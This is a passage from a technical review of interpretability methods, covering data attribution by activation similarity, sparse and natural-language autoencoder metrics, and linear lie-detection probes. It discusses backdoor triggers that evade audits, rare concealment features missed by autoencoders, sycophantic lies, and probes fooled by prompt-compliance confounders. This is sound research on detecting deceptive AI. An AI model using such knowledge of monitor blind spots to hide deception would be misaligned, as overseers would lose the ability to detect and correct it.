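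- The ranking of training examples should change when an untrained network replaces the trained one. Otherwise, it reflects the inputs and not what the network has learned.
- The most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicted.
- If a class combines several subclasses, such as cats and frogs within "animal", the most similar example should come from the same subclass.

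They tested these requirements on small classifiers for images, text and tables. The scores are the share of test inputs that met the second and third requirements.

| Similarity measure | Depends on training | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
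| Dot product, last hidden layer | No | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | No | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine, gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Choosing between Euclidean and cosine distance made a negligible difference here, and the choice of layer mattered more. Neighbors in the last hidden layer matched subclasses no better than neighbors in the raw input, but using all the layers helped. However, on some datasets the rankings based on all the layers barely changed when an untrained network replaced the trained one, so convincing examples may be weak evidence of what the network learned.

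The dot product did badly because it tends to give longer vectors higher scores. Hanawa and colleagues found that measures of this type, including several based on gradients, selected the same few examples with very large vectors, whatever the test input was.

Cosine similarity between gradients did best. An example's gradient describes how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on that example. But the same-class test favors this measure, because a training example's gradient depends on its label, which gives examples with the predicted label an advantage. Activation distance doesn't use the labels. Results from these small classifiers are also weak evidence about language models, where a few dominant coordinates can make Euclidean and cosine distance disagree much more.

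### Tracing behavior back to training data

Recent work uses activation similarity to look for the training examples responsible for a behavior. Similarity alone can't show that these examples caused the behavior. The direct test is to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the behavior changes.

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri ran this test in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). The language model OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, during a training stage that used 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected responses. For 150 such requests, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the model's earlier refusal from that of its later harmful answer, then averaged the differences into one vector. They did the same subtraction for each training pair and ranked the pairs by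 the cosine similarity between their difference and that vector.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the pairs' accepted and rejected labels instead reduced harmful responses by 78%. With 30,000 pairs removed, the activation method did better than a gradient-based ranking and a language model that rated toxicity, but it did worse than both with the smallest number removed.

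Comparing differences has an advantage over comparing raw activations, because subtraction cancels any vector that all activations share. Goodfire tested only cosine similarity, so the experiment doesn't show whether another distance would work better. Twenty language models had written the responses, and the researchers tried different ways of ranking them to find the four most responsible for the harmful behavior. Each method identified a different four. The most effective four to remove were found by using each pair's highest cosine with any of the 150 differences, instead of its cosine with their average.

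Training examples can resemble a behavior without contributing much to it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a set of mostly unrelated questions were then harmful. Retraining without the 20% of examples with the highest gradient-based influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, while retraining without the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made little difference.

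A safety classifier separated a mix of good and bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. But the influence scores were at least as good for choosing which examples to remove. An activation distance that groups all the bad advice together could therefore miss the examples that matter most.

The query can also determine whether the search works. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports how well activation similarity finds training examples planted to make a model misbehave when it sees a trigger. The score was 0.492 when the query contained the trigger, though it varied widely between runs (±0.283). Without the trigger, it fell to 0.075, below the 0.105 of a random ranking. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could therefore find nothing suspicious among the neighbors of an ordinary prompt and wrongly clear the model.

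A single query also tends to retrieve examples with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (2026) tries to avoid this by replacing the single example with a direction that represents a concept. The full method uses gradients, but projecting activations onto the direction approximates it and is over 20 times faster. *Concept Influence* reports that this approximation remains competitive when the training examples and test questions come from closely matching domains. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) instead combines activations with their gradients, and finds harmful training examples better with both than with either alone.

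Methods that use different information often disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Rankings based on activations, gradients, shared words and separate text-embedding models agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Even methods that used the same kind of information agreed only moderately on the full ranking. Schoenegger and Roth scored activation similarity with the dot product, so differences in the activations' lengths may have contributed to the disagreement.

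### Better reconstruction, worse neighbors

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, used nearest neighbors to predict when an image classifier is wrong. They approximated each image's activation and subtracted the approximation to get a remainder. They then measured the distance from this remainder to its 100th-nearest neighbor among the remainders of correctly classified training images from the predicted class. A large distance suggested that the prediction was wrong.

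One approximation used the top 256 principal components, and another used a sparse autoencoder with 32 of its 6,144 entries active. The autoencoder was slightly more accurate, leaving 26.2% of the variance unexplained compared with 27.8% for the principal components. But its residuals predicted errors less well, with an AUROC of 0.726 compared with 0.766.

Shin and Kim attribute this to the autoencoder using different dictionary entries for each image. The directions it removes therefore vary between images, which can push the leftovers of similar images apart. Principal components remove the same 256 directions from every activation, so the leftovers of similar images remain comparable.

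The study also found that restricting the pool of neighbors to the predicted class improved AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, averaged over the variants tested. By comparison, the choice of distance made a difference of 1.5 points, and the choice of approximation 2.1. Most of this benefit disappeared when the score was combined with the classifier's own confidence, which already contained much of the same information as the predicted class.

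The experiment shows that a smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more useful neighbors, even when both approximations start from the same activations. But these are neighbors among the leftovers, so it doesn't show that the autoencoder's reconstructions have worse neighbors than the reconstructions from principal components.

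## Judging an approximate copy of an activation

Some explanations replace an activation with a copy built from simpler parts, such as a few named features or a paragraph of text. Researchers then treat the explanation as good if the copy is close to the original. A copy that is close in Euclidean distance can still change the model's predictions a lot, and some distant copies preserve them. A copy can also leave out a rare feature that matters for safety, even if it is close to the original or preserves the predictions.

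### How a sparse autoencoder makes its copy

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values z₁ to zₘ, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds up the results, which gives the copy x̂. Standard training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the original and the copy. The second term, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, pushes the feature values toward zero so that only a few are active for each token. TopK autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the k largest values.

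The first term weights errors equally in every direction, so training favors large or common features. Learning a small or rare feature hardly reduces the average error, even if the model's behavior depends on that feature.

### Squared error and output KL

Researchers usually report the squared error as a fraction, and its value depends on the denominator. Suppose the average activation accounts for 90% of a typical activation's squared length. A copy that always equals the average activation then has an error of 10% relative to the squared length, but 100% relative to the variance.

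Dividing the error by the variance doesn't solve the problem of dominant directions. A copy that kept only the two dominant directions Holmström and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B would have an error of at most 2%, but would lose the token's language.

The second score, output KL, measures the downstream effect of replacing the original with the copy. In the toy model from the first section, candidate D would be a perfect copy of the query by this score but the second-worst of the four by squared error.

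Many papers instead report the change in the model's loss, often relative to the increase caused by setting the activation to zero. This can make a poor copy look good. If the loss is 3 with the original activation, 12 with zeros and 3.5 with the copy, the copy "recovers" 94% of the loss, although an increase of 0.5 is large for a language model.

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL to loss because loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If that probability stays at 20% while the most likely wrong answer changes from "cup" to "parliament", the loss doesn't change but the KL is large. A reader replied that such differences between wrong answers may be noise that an explanation can ignore. That depends on the purpose, because someone investigating a model's mistakes needs the copy to reproduce them.

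### Copies compared with random points

Gurnee tested whether the errors of sparse autoencoders change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. For each activation in a sample of 2 million tokens from GPT-2 Small, he measured the Euclidean distance to the autoencoder's copy, then picked a random point at the same distance from the activation. In the residual stream, substituting the copies caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as substituting the random points, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

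The penalty on feature values tends to make copies too short, but this did not cause the gap, since giving the original activation the copy's length caused almost no KL divergence. When Gurnee replaced a single activation, the gap remained above a factor of two at the affected token, so it did not come only from errors that build up over many tokens.

The result suggested that autoencoders systematically lose information that the model uses. One reader proposed a more favorable explanation, that an autoencoder might find the directions the model reads but get their strengths slightly wrong. Its errors would then lie along those directions, whereas a random error is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so the model can correct it as noise. Gurnee replied that the errors varied too much to fit this explanation neatly. Many copies did about as much harm as random points, while others did far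 more.

### Why a Euclidean ball was an unfair baseline

Gurnee also suspected that the baseline itself was a problem. A random point at a fixed Euclidean distance is equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The decoder learns its directions from real activations, so the copy's errors tend to lie in the directions where real activations vary more.

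Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates but vary in only 500 directions, and the model ignores the other 500. A random error then has, on average, half of its squared length in directions that don't matter. For small changes, KL divergence grows in proportion to squared length, so a copy whose error lies entirely in the 500 directions that matter causes, on average, twice as much KL as a random error of the same length, even if the copy has no special defect. For the ratio to be 4.5, activations would have to vary in only about 222 of the 1,000 directions.

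The pullback Fisher metric G gives the general rule. For a small error of length ε in a random direction, the average KL is

½ ε² × tr(G) / n

where tr(G), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of G and n is the number of coordinates. If the errors follow the covariance Σ of the activations instead, tr(G)/n becomes roughly tr(GΣ)/tr(Σ), which gives more weight to directions with more variance. The second number is larger whenever the model is more sensitive in the directions where its activations vary most.

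Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a fairer baseline. They drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, then moved the original activation along the difference between them. They avoided moving from the original directly toward another activation, because that partly subtracts the original, which changes the output more. (This also weakens an earlier finding by Heimersheim and Mendel that moving toward a real activation affects GPT-2 more than moving toward an artificial one. Once the directions no longer included the original, the difference was minimal.)

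The new baseline closed most of the gap. In layer 6, copies and covariance-matched errors caused nearly the same KL divergence, regardless of how many features the autoencoder used. In other layers, the match was generally closer than before but varied considerably. Differences between pairs of real activations gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on the normal distribution.

The new comparison largely refutes the claim that sparse autoencoders make unusually harmful errors, at least in GPT-2 Small, but it isn't evidence that they preserve what the model uses. A good explanation should leave out the parts that matter least, so its errors should do less harm than typical differences of the same length. In layer 6, the autoencoders' errors did about as much harm as those differences.

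### Training the copy to preserve the output

If Euclidean distance is the wrong target, one alternative is to train on the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the squared error with the KL divergence between the language model's original predictions and its predictions when the copy replaces the activation. They kept the penalty on feature values and left the language model unchanged.

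Very different activations can lead to the same prediction, so this end-to-end autoencoder's copy might produce the right prediction through computations in the later layers that the model never uses. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third type of autoencoder with an added penalty on squared error in all later layers. They compared three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts.

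| Trained to match | Average active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both end-to-end types raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard type did. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computing time doesn't fully explain the gain, since doubling the training data for the standard type brought no noticeable improvement.

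Copies from the output-only type did lead to much larger errors in the later layers than copies from the standard type, and two training runs with different random seeds found quite different features. Many sets of features can produce the same predictions, so output KL alone doesn't determine which set is right. Adding the later layers to the training target brought the errors in those layers close to those of the standard type and made the features similar across seeds.

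Squared error doesn't guarantee stable features either. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, the reconstruction error can seem to have settled while runs with different seeds still produce different dictionaries.

Lee and Heimersheim added one feature at a time to activations where it was inactive. With about 30 active features per token in each autoencoder, the features trained only on the output changed predictions least, although one might expect that training to give them a stronger effect. Standard features had more effect than those of the third type for small changes, but the difference shrank for larger ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the output-only features point in more evenly spread directions, which would make them behave more like random directions.

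Braun and colleagues tested how well the active features work together as a copy of the activation, while Lee and Heimersheim tested what happens when a feature appears where it doesn't belong. The evidence that end-to-end training produces compact copies is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds individually powerful features.

### Features of the activations or features of the model?

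Braun and colleagues worried that standard autoencoders learn more about the dataset than about the network's computation. An activation is a transformed version of the input, so it contains patterns from the data even if no later layer uses them. You can't tell from a single layer's activations which patterns the model goes on to use. In one case Braun and colleagues found, the standard autoencoder accurately copied a direction that had little effect on the output, while the third type did not.

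Even when an autoencoder captures patterns the model uses, it can divide them into the wrong features. Suppose every text is in French or English and is about cooking or law, and later layers read the language and the topic separately. The model then has four features, two of them active at a time. An autoencoder can make equally good copies using "French cooking", "French law", "English cooking" and "English law", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors these combined features, although the model doesn't compute with them. Both sets of features produce identical copies, so their squared error and output KL are the same.

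The sparsity penalty doesn't always favor combinations. If three features of one kind and three of another are active at once, describing them separately takes six entries, while describing every pair takes nine. But which description is sparser depends on the data, and the model may use the less sparse one.

Defenders of activation-based methods answer that readers can still learn from a label like "French cooking" which concepts are present, and that this is most of what people want from an explanation. Critics reply that the raw coordinates also contain all the information, without error, so containing the right information can't be enough. But the critics overlook readability, which raw coordinates lack. A better answer to them is to change a feature and check whether the output changes as its label predicts. However, this test relies on the later layers, so it supports the critics' main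 point that the activations of one layer aren't enough to determine which features the model uses.

The Fisher cost, ½ δᵀGδ, estimates how much the output will be affected when changing a feature shifts the activation by δ. Picozzi set one active autoencoder feature at a time to zero in Pythia-410M, in 303 interventions covering 57 features. The rank correlation with measured KL was 0.997 for the Fisher cost and 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation.

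Size was thus a decent guide to which features matter, and Fisher cost was an almost perfect one. Removing one feature is usually a much smaller change than swapping one activation for another, which may be why a local approximation worked so well here. The experiment covers only features that the autoencoder found, because a feature missing from the dictionary has no entry to set to zero.

### When the copy predicts better than the original

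In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) present an autoencoder whose copies have high squared error and high KL, and argue that neither is a defect. For each token, ScopeSAE copies the activation from the layer that a gradient-based score ranks as most important for the prediction. Replacing Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's own activations with these copies lowered its average loss by 0.20, which means the model predicted text better.

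The KL of 495 they report for ScopeSAE is far too large to be an average per token. Their fine-tuning code sums the KL over all the tokens in a passage. If the reported scores are also sums, over passages of 512 tokens, the fourth column gives the KL per token.

| Autoencoder | Squared error | Reported KL | KL per token | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 | 0.97 | −0.20 |
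| ScopeSAE after fine-tuning on KL | Not given | 98 | 0.19 | +0.07 |
| TopK, one layer | 0.13 | 109 | 0.21 | +0.10 |
| RouteSAE, learned choice of layer | 0.17 | 83 | 0.16 | +0.11 |

Zeng and colleagues attribute ScopeSAE's higher squared error to its discarding parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, but their own experiment casts doubt on this. They split each error into a part along the gradient of the correct token's log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back to the copy raised the loss by 0.33, whereas adding back an irrelevant part would have changed nothing. The perpendicular part excludes only one direction out of 2,048, so it can still affect the model's output through the others. A simpler reason for the higher squared error may be that one dictionary has to cover activations from nine layers.

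They attribute the KL to the copies moving probability toward the correct token, which is partly right. The score used to choose the layer depends on the correct next token, but using the model's own top guess instead lowered the loss by almost the same amount, so the copies don't need access to the correct token. The loss fell by 0.438 on tokens where the model's top guess was right and rose by 0.144 where it was wrong, so the copies seem to make the model more confident in its existing top guess.

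Greater confidence probably doesn't explain all of the KL. Suppose the top guess has a probability of 50%, and the copy raises it to 77.5% while shrinking all the others in proportion. If the guess is right, the loss falls by the measured 0.438, but the KL is only 0.18. For the KL to average 0.97, the copies would have to push many guesses close to certainty or also rearrange the probabilities of other tokens. Nor does a high KL generally indicate better predictions, since two older types of autoencoder had KLs of about 650 without lowering the loss.

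The fine-tuning experiment is the clearest test. Zeng and colleagues kept the same encoder and active features but trained the decoder to match the original predictions. The KL fell by 80% and the improvement in loss disappeared. ScopeSAE's decoder could therefore have copied the model's behavior much more closely with the same features.

ScopeSAE may still be good at finding features, since it produced 5,319 that passed the study's interpretability filter, compared with 2,916 for TopK. But a lower loss means only that the altered model predicts text better, and the copy may not represent the original model any better. The higher KL is a defect for someone who wants to know why the model made a mistake.

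### Copies made from text

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

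The score again depends on a distance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the cosine between the original and the rebuilt activation, and corrects it for the similarity that any two activations share:

(cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and originals they weren't rebuilt from. With a floor of 0.9, a cosine of 0.95 becomes a score of 0.5.

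A high score, even after this correction, shows that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this doesn't prove the text correctly describes what the activation does. The verbalizer and reconstructor could share a code in which a false statement reliably stands for a particular activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 40 conversations to test whether a score that identifies the right activation also detects false claims about it. A scoring model rated an activation's own description above those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The researchers then falsified one, two or four claims in the right description while keeping it fluent. The original scored higher than these altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give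 50%. A reconstruction score can therefore be excellent for identifying the right activation but almost useless for checking a particular claim, such as whether the model detected that it was being tested.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to scoring a single rebuilt activation. Under squared error, the best guess is the average of all activations that fit the description. Suppose one description fits activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best guess for both is (0, 0), with a squared error of 1, so the score does not favor either description. Lek and colleagues instead model the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. In three model families, this kept the benefits of the usual training while slowing the growth of unsupported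 claims.

More training on reconstruction can also make explanations worse. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or reveal that the model silently made something up. Scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but longer training lowered scores on some of the auditing evaluations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* treats a description as implausible if, for example, it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. Training lowered the share of plausible descriptions from 21% to 7.6% when the verbalizer started out relatively plausible, and raised it only from 0.08% to 0.7% when the verbalizer started out implausible.

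### How a rare feature disappears from the average

Suppose a feature for concealing information is active on one token in 100,000, and on those tokens it supplies 10% of the activation's squared length. An autoencoder that leaves it out increases its average relative error by only 0.000001. If the omission also causes a KL of 3 on each of those tokens, the average KL rises by only 0.00003. An auditor using either average would see almost no difference between an autoencoder that has the feature and one that doesn't.

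Training an autoencoder on output KL gives more weight to features that strongly affect the model's predictions on the training texts. If the model never conceals anything in those texts, this training does little to make the autoencoder include a feature involved in concealment. A standard autoencoder, trained on squared error, might still include the feature if it is active often enough to reduce that error.

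A larger dictionary may not be enough either. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that larger and smaller autoencoders mostly have high error on the same contexts. A linear function of the original activation also predicted about half of the error vector. Some of the error is therefore systematic, and it could contain features that the dictionary lacks.

An auditor should therefore measure both scores on examples of the behavior being audited, as well as on ordinary text, and keep the error vector x − x̂ to study separately. If the model gives a deceptive answer when the error is added back to the copy, but not when it runs on the copy alone, then the list of active features left out something the model needed for that answer. This could happen even if the autoencoder's average error is small, and the list might contain no feature related to deception.

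## Comparing probe directions for truth and deception

The directions of two lie-detecting probes can have a cosine similarity near zero even when the probes rank almost every answer in the same order, so a low cosine is weak evidence that they detect different things. Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by the covariance of the test activations, is much better than ordinary cosine at predicting whether a probe for one kind of lie will work on another. But computing it requires labeled examples of the second kind, so it can't be used to validate a probe for a kind of deception that nobody has collected examples of. It also doesn't show whether adding a probe's direction to the activations would make the model more honest.

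### Which lies a truth probe catches

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues trained probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B to separate true statements from false ones. They used five types of statement: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical (99 is less than 100), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical (whether an action is wrong). Each probe was a logistic regression on the average activation over a statement's tokens.

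Most probes also worked on types of statement they were not trained on. One trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, the AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

To collect sycophantic lies, the team asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a suggested answer from a made-up expert, such as a Stanford physics professor. An answer counted as a lie if the expert suggested a different answer and the model switched to it, and as honest if the expert suggested the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe couldn't tell the two apart just by detecting agreement. However, the switched answers may not be lies. The model may have come to represent the expert's answers as true,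 in which case a truth probe would be right not to flag them as lies.

A probe trained on all the domains together also performed well on sycophantic lies. The activations therefore contain directions that separate honest from dishonest answers in every domain tested, even though a probe trained on one domain may not find them. The best of these shared directions had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on a benchmark about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, the team still found others that worked in one domain but did little better than guessing elsewhere. So two truth probes can rely on a mixture of shared and separate signals.

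Sycophancy may not be a single category either. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tested probes for Llama 3.2-3B on five sycophancy datasets. The datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Each test set had at most 40 examples, so the exact cluster boundaries are uncertain.

### Why plain cosine misses shared signals

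For each pair of domains, Ying and colleagues trained a reference probe on the target domain and measured its similarity to the probe from the source domain. They checked how well this similarity predicted the source probe's AUROC on the target domain. Mahalanobis cosine similarity had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for plain cosine. Plain cosine was close to zero for most pairs, whether or not the probes transferred.

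Plain cosine fails because most of the activations' variance lies in a small part of the space. The activations have 8,192 coordinates but fewer than 200 effective dimensions. A probe's weights in the other directions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully toward the plain cosine.

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in 100 directions and 0.01 in the other 8,092. Two probes have identical weights in the first 100 directions, with length 1, and unrelated weights in the rest, with length 3. The plain cosine between the probes is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. But the unrelated weights add only 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0009 to the variance of each probe's scores, while the shared weights add 1. The cosine weighted by Σ equals the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is about 0.999.

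Two probes for the same property can also have a plain cosine below 1. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. Any two versions of a probe shared three-quarters of their training questions, but the lowest cosine between any two versions had a median of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median was 0.99 when the direction was instead the difference between the two classes' average activations.

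This instability may explain why the two papers by Ying and colleagues report different results for plain cosine. For truth probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, the first paper reports an R² of 0.56, while the follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, reports 0.44. Both report 0.98 for the Mahalanobis version. A likely but unconfirmed explanation is that the training split or the penalty on large weights changed, which could alter the plain cosines without altering the scores much.

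The follow-up tested other layers, models and subjects, including gender classification and a mix of eight language benchmarks. The table compares the full covariance with a simpler version that uses only each coordinate's variance.

| Setting | R² with full covariance | R² with variances only |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | 0.980 | 0.438 |
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B, three other layers | 0.963–0.990 | 0.422–0.620 |
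| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.438 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.717 |
| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.675 |
| Language benchmarks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.002 |

The R² of plain cosine fell as low as 0.06. Standardizing each coordinate before comparing probes does not replace using the full covariance, because it ignores the correlations between coordinates, which also matter. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which corrects for unstable covariance estimates, changed the full-covariance results by at most 0.001.

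### Why similarity and AUROC rise together

Suppose a new domain has equal numbers of true and false answers, and the scores in each class follow a normal distribution. Let δ be the difference between the classes' average activations and V the within-class covariance. A probe with weights w gives the two classes average scores that differ by wᵀδ. Dividing this by the standard deviation within a class gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

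s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀVw)

AUROC is the chance that a random true answer scores above a random false one. The difference between two such scores has mean wᵀδ and variance 2wᵀVw, so

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

The best possible linear probe for the domain, called the Fisher discriminant, has weights r = V⁻¹δ. Its own signal-to-noise ratio is z = √(δᵀV⁻¹δ). The similarity between w and r uses the total covariance, which also includes the gap between the classes:

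Σ = V + ¼δδᵀ

Because Vr = δ, the three products needed for the similarity are

wᵀΣr = wᵀδ (1 + z²/4)

wᵀΣw = wᵀVw (1 + s²/4)

rᵀΣr = z² (1 + z²/4)

Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives

similarity = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When the reference probe separates the classes very well, z is large and this approaches s/√(4 + s²). The next table gives values in that limit, along with the straight line 0.5 + 0.564 × similarity, which passes through the center of the curve.

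| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Similarity | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

Similarity and AUROC both level off at nearly the same rate as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels is s/√(4 + s²), so the similarity equals the old probe's correlation with the labels divided by the reference probe's. When the reference probe is nearly perfect, its scores almost match the labels, and the similarity measures how well the old probe predicts them. AUROC measures nearly the same thing, so an R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. It confirms that probes with low plain cosines can share a signal, but it doesn't show that geometry alone predicts transfer.

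### When the prediction fails

The covariance has to include the gap between the classes. Using V instead of Σ changes the similarity to s/z, which doesn't level off as AUROC does, and R² falls to 0.83. The reference probe also has to be close to the best separator. With difference-of-means probes, whose weights are δ, R² falls to 0.79.

The same similarity can also correspond to different AUROCs, depending on how well the classes are separated. If the separation z is 1, even the best linear probe has an AUROC of only 0.76, so an old probe that matches it has a similarity of 1 but an AUROC of 0.76. If z is 20, a similarity of 1 means an AUROC of almost 1. In simulated domains with z between 0.1 and 2, a single line relating similarity to AUROC had an R² of only 0.67.

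Ying and colleagues estimate that z exceeds 20 in all their real datasets. These estimates are probably too high, because they come from training sets with fewer examples than coordinates, where a linear probe can separate almost any labels. The lowest AUROC they mention for probes tested on the domain they were trained on is 0.95, which corresponds to a z of only about 2.3. The explanation for why one line fits every domain depends on these estimates, although the measured R² doesn't.

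Lies may be rare, and class imbalance can lower the similarity between probes. With balanced classes, a probe with an s of 2 has a similarity of 0.71 to a near-perfect reference probe. If only 1% of answers are lies, the similarity drops to about 0.20, although the probe's AUROC is still 0.92. A useful probe could therefore look unrelated to the lies it detects when similarity is computed on ordinary traffic.

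How the probes are trained can also change the conclusions drawn from their similarity. Ying and colleagues report that post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood. In the two pairs of Qwen models they tested, they found this only when they penalized large probe weights more heavily.

The largest practical limitation is that a researcher needs labeled examples from the new domain to train the reference probe, and those examples would also be enough to measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The similarity between the two probes can help explain why the old one transferred or failed, but a researcher can't compute it for a new kind of deception without examples.

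### Similar probes can share a mistake

High similarity between two probe directions doesn't show that the probes detect deception, because both may detect something else that accompanied it in their training data. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science and history in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and each probe transferred perfectly to the other subjects. But every lie followed the same role-play prompt, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have detected the prompt.

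von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of failure more thoroughly. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant consistently said, even when it fit the character's beliefs. Someone who wants a probe to detect an intention to mislead might label these answers differently.

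In the first test, true answers followed the assistant's prompt and false ones followed the character's, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The second test placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. The third test asked simple arithmetic questions and specified a format that only the wrong answer followed. For example, the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of selected probes on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

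| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

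The first four probes did about equally well when the prompts differed, but two fell below chance when the prompts were the same. On the format test, all four usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. They agreed there because they responded to compliance with the instruction rather than to truth.

The second row shows how a sensible training design can leave such a confounder in place. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a method in which each statement appears once after an honest system prompt and once after a dishonest one, and the probe learns to tell which prompt preceded it. Researchers drop the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. The probe could still use the model's intention to tell the prompts apart, but it could also use the instruction itself.

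von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on facts and also on questions where the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. They included both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question, so truth and compliance pointed in opposite directions. Its perfect score on the format test is therefore expected. Its 0.976 on the characters is more informative, since the training data contained none of them.

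A probe that passes known tests can still fail on a new one. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the format test, on a test that separated truth from how likely an answer was, and on one that separated truth from a character's private beliefs. But its AUROC fell to 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

### A failed transfer doesn't mean the signal is missing

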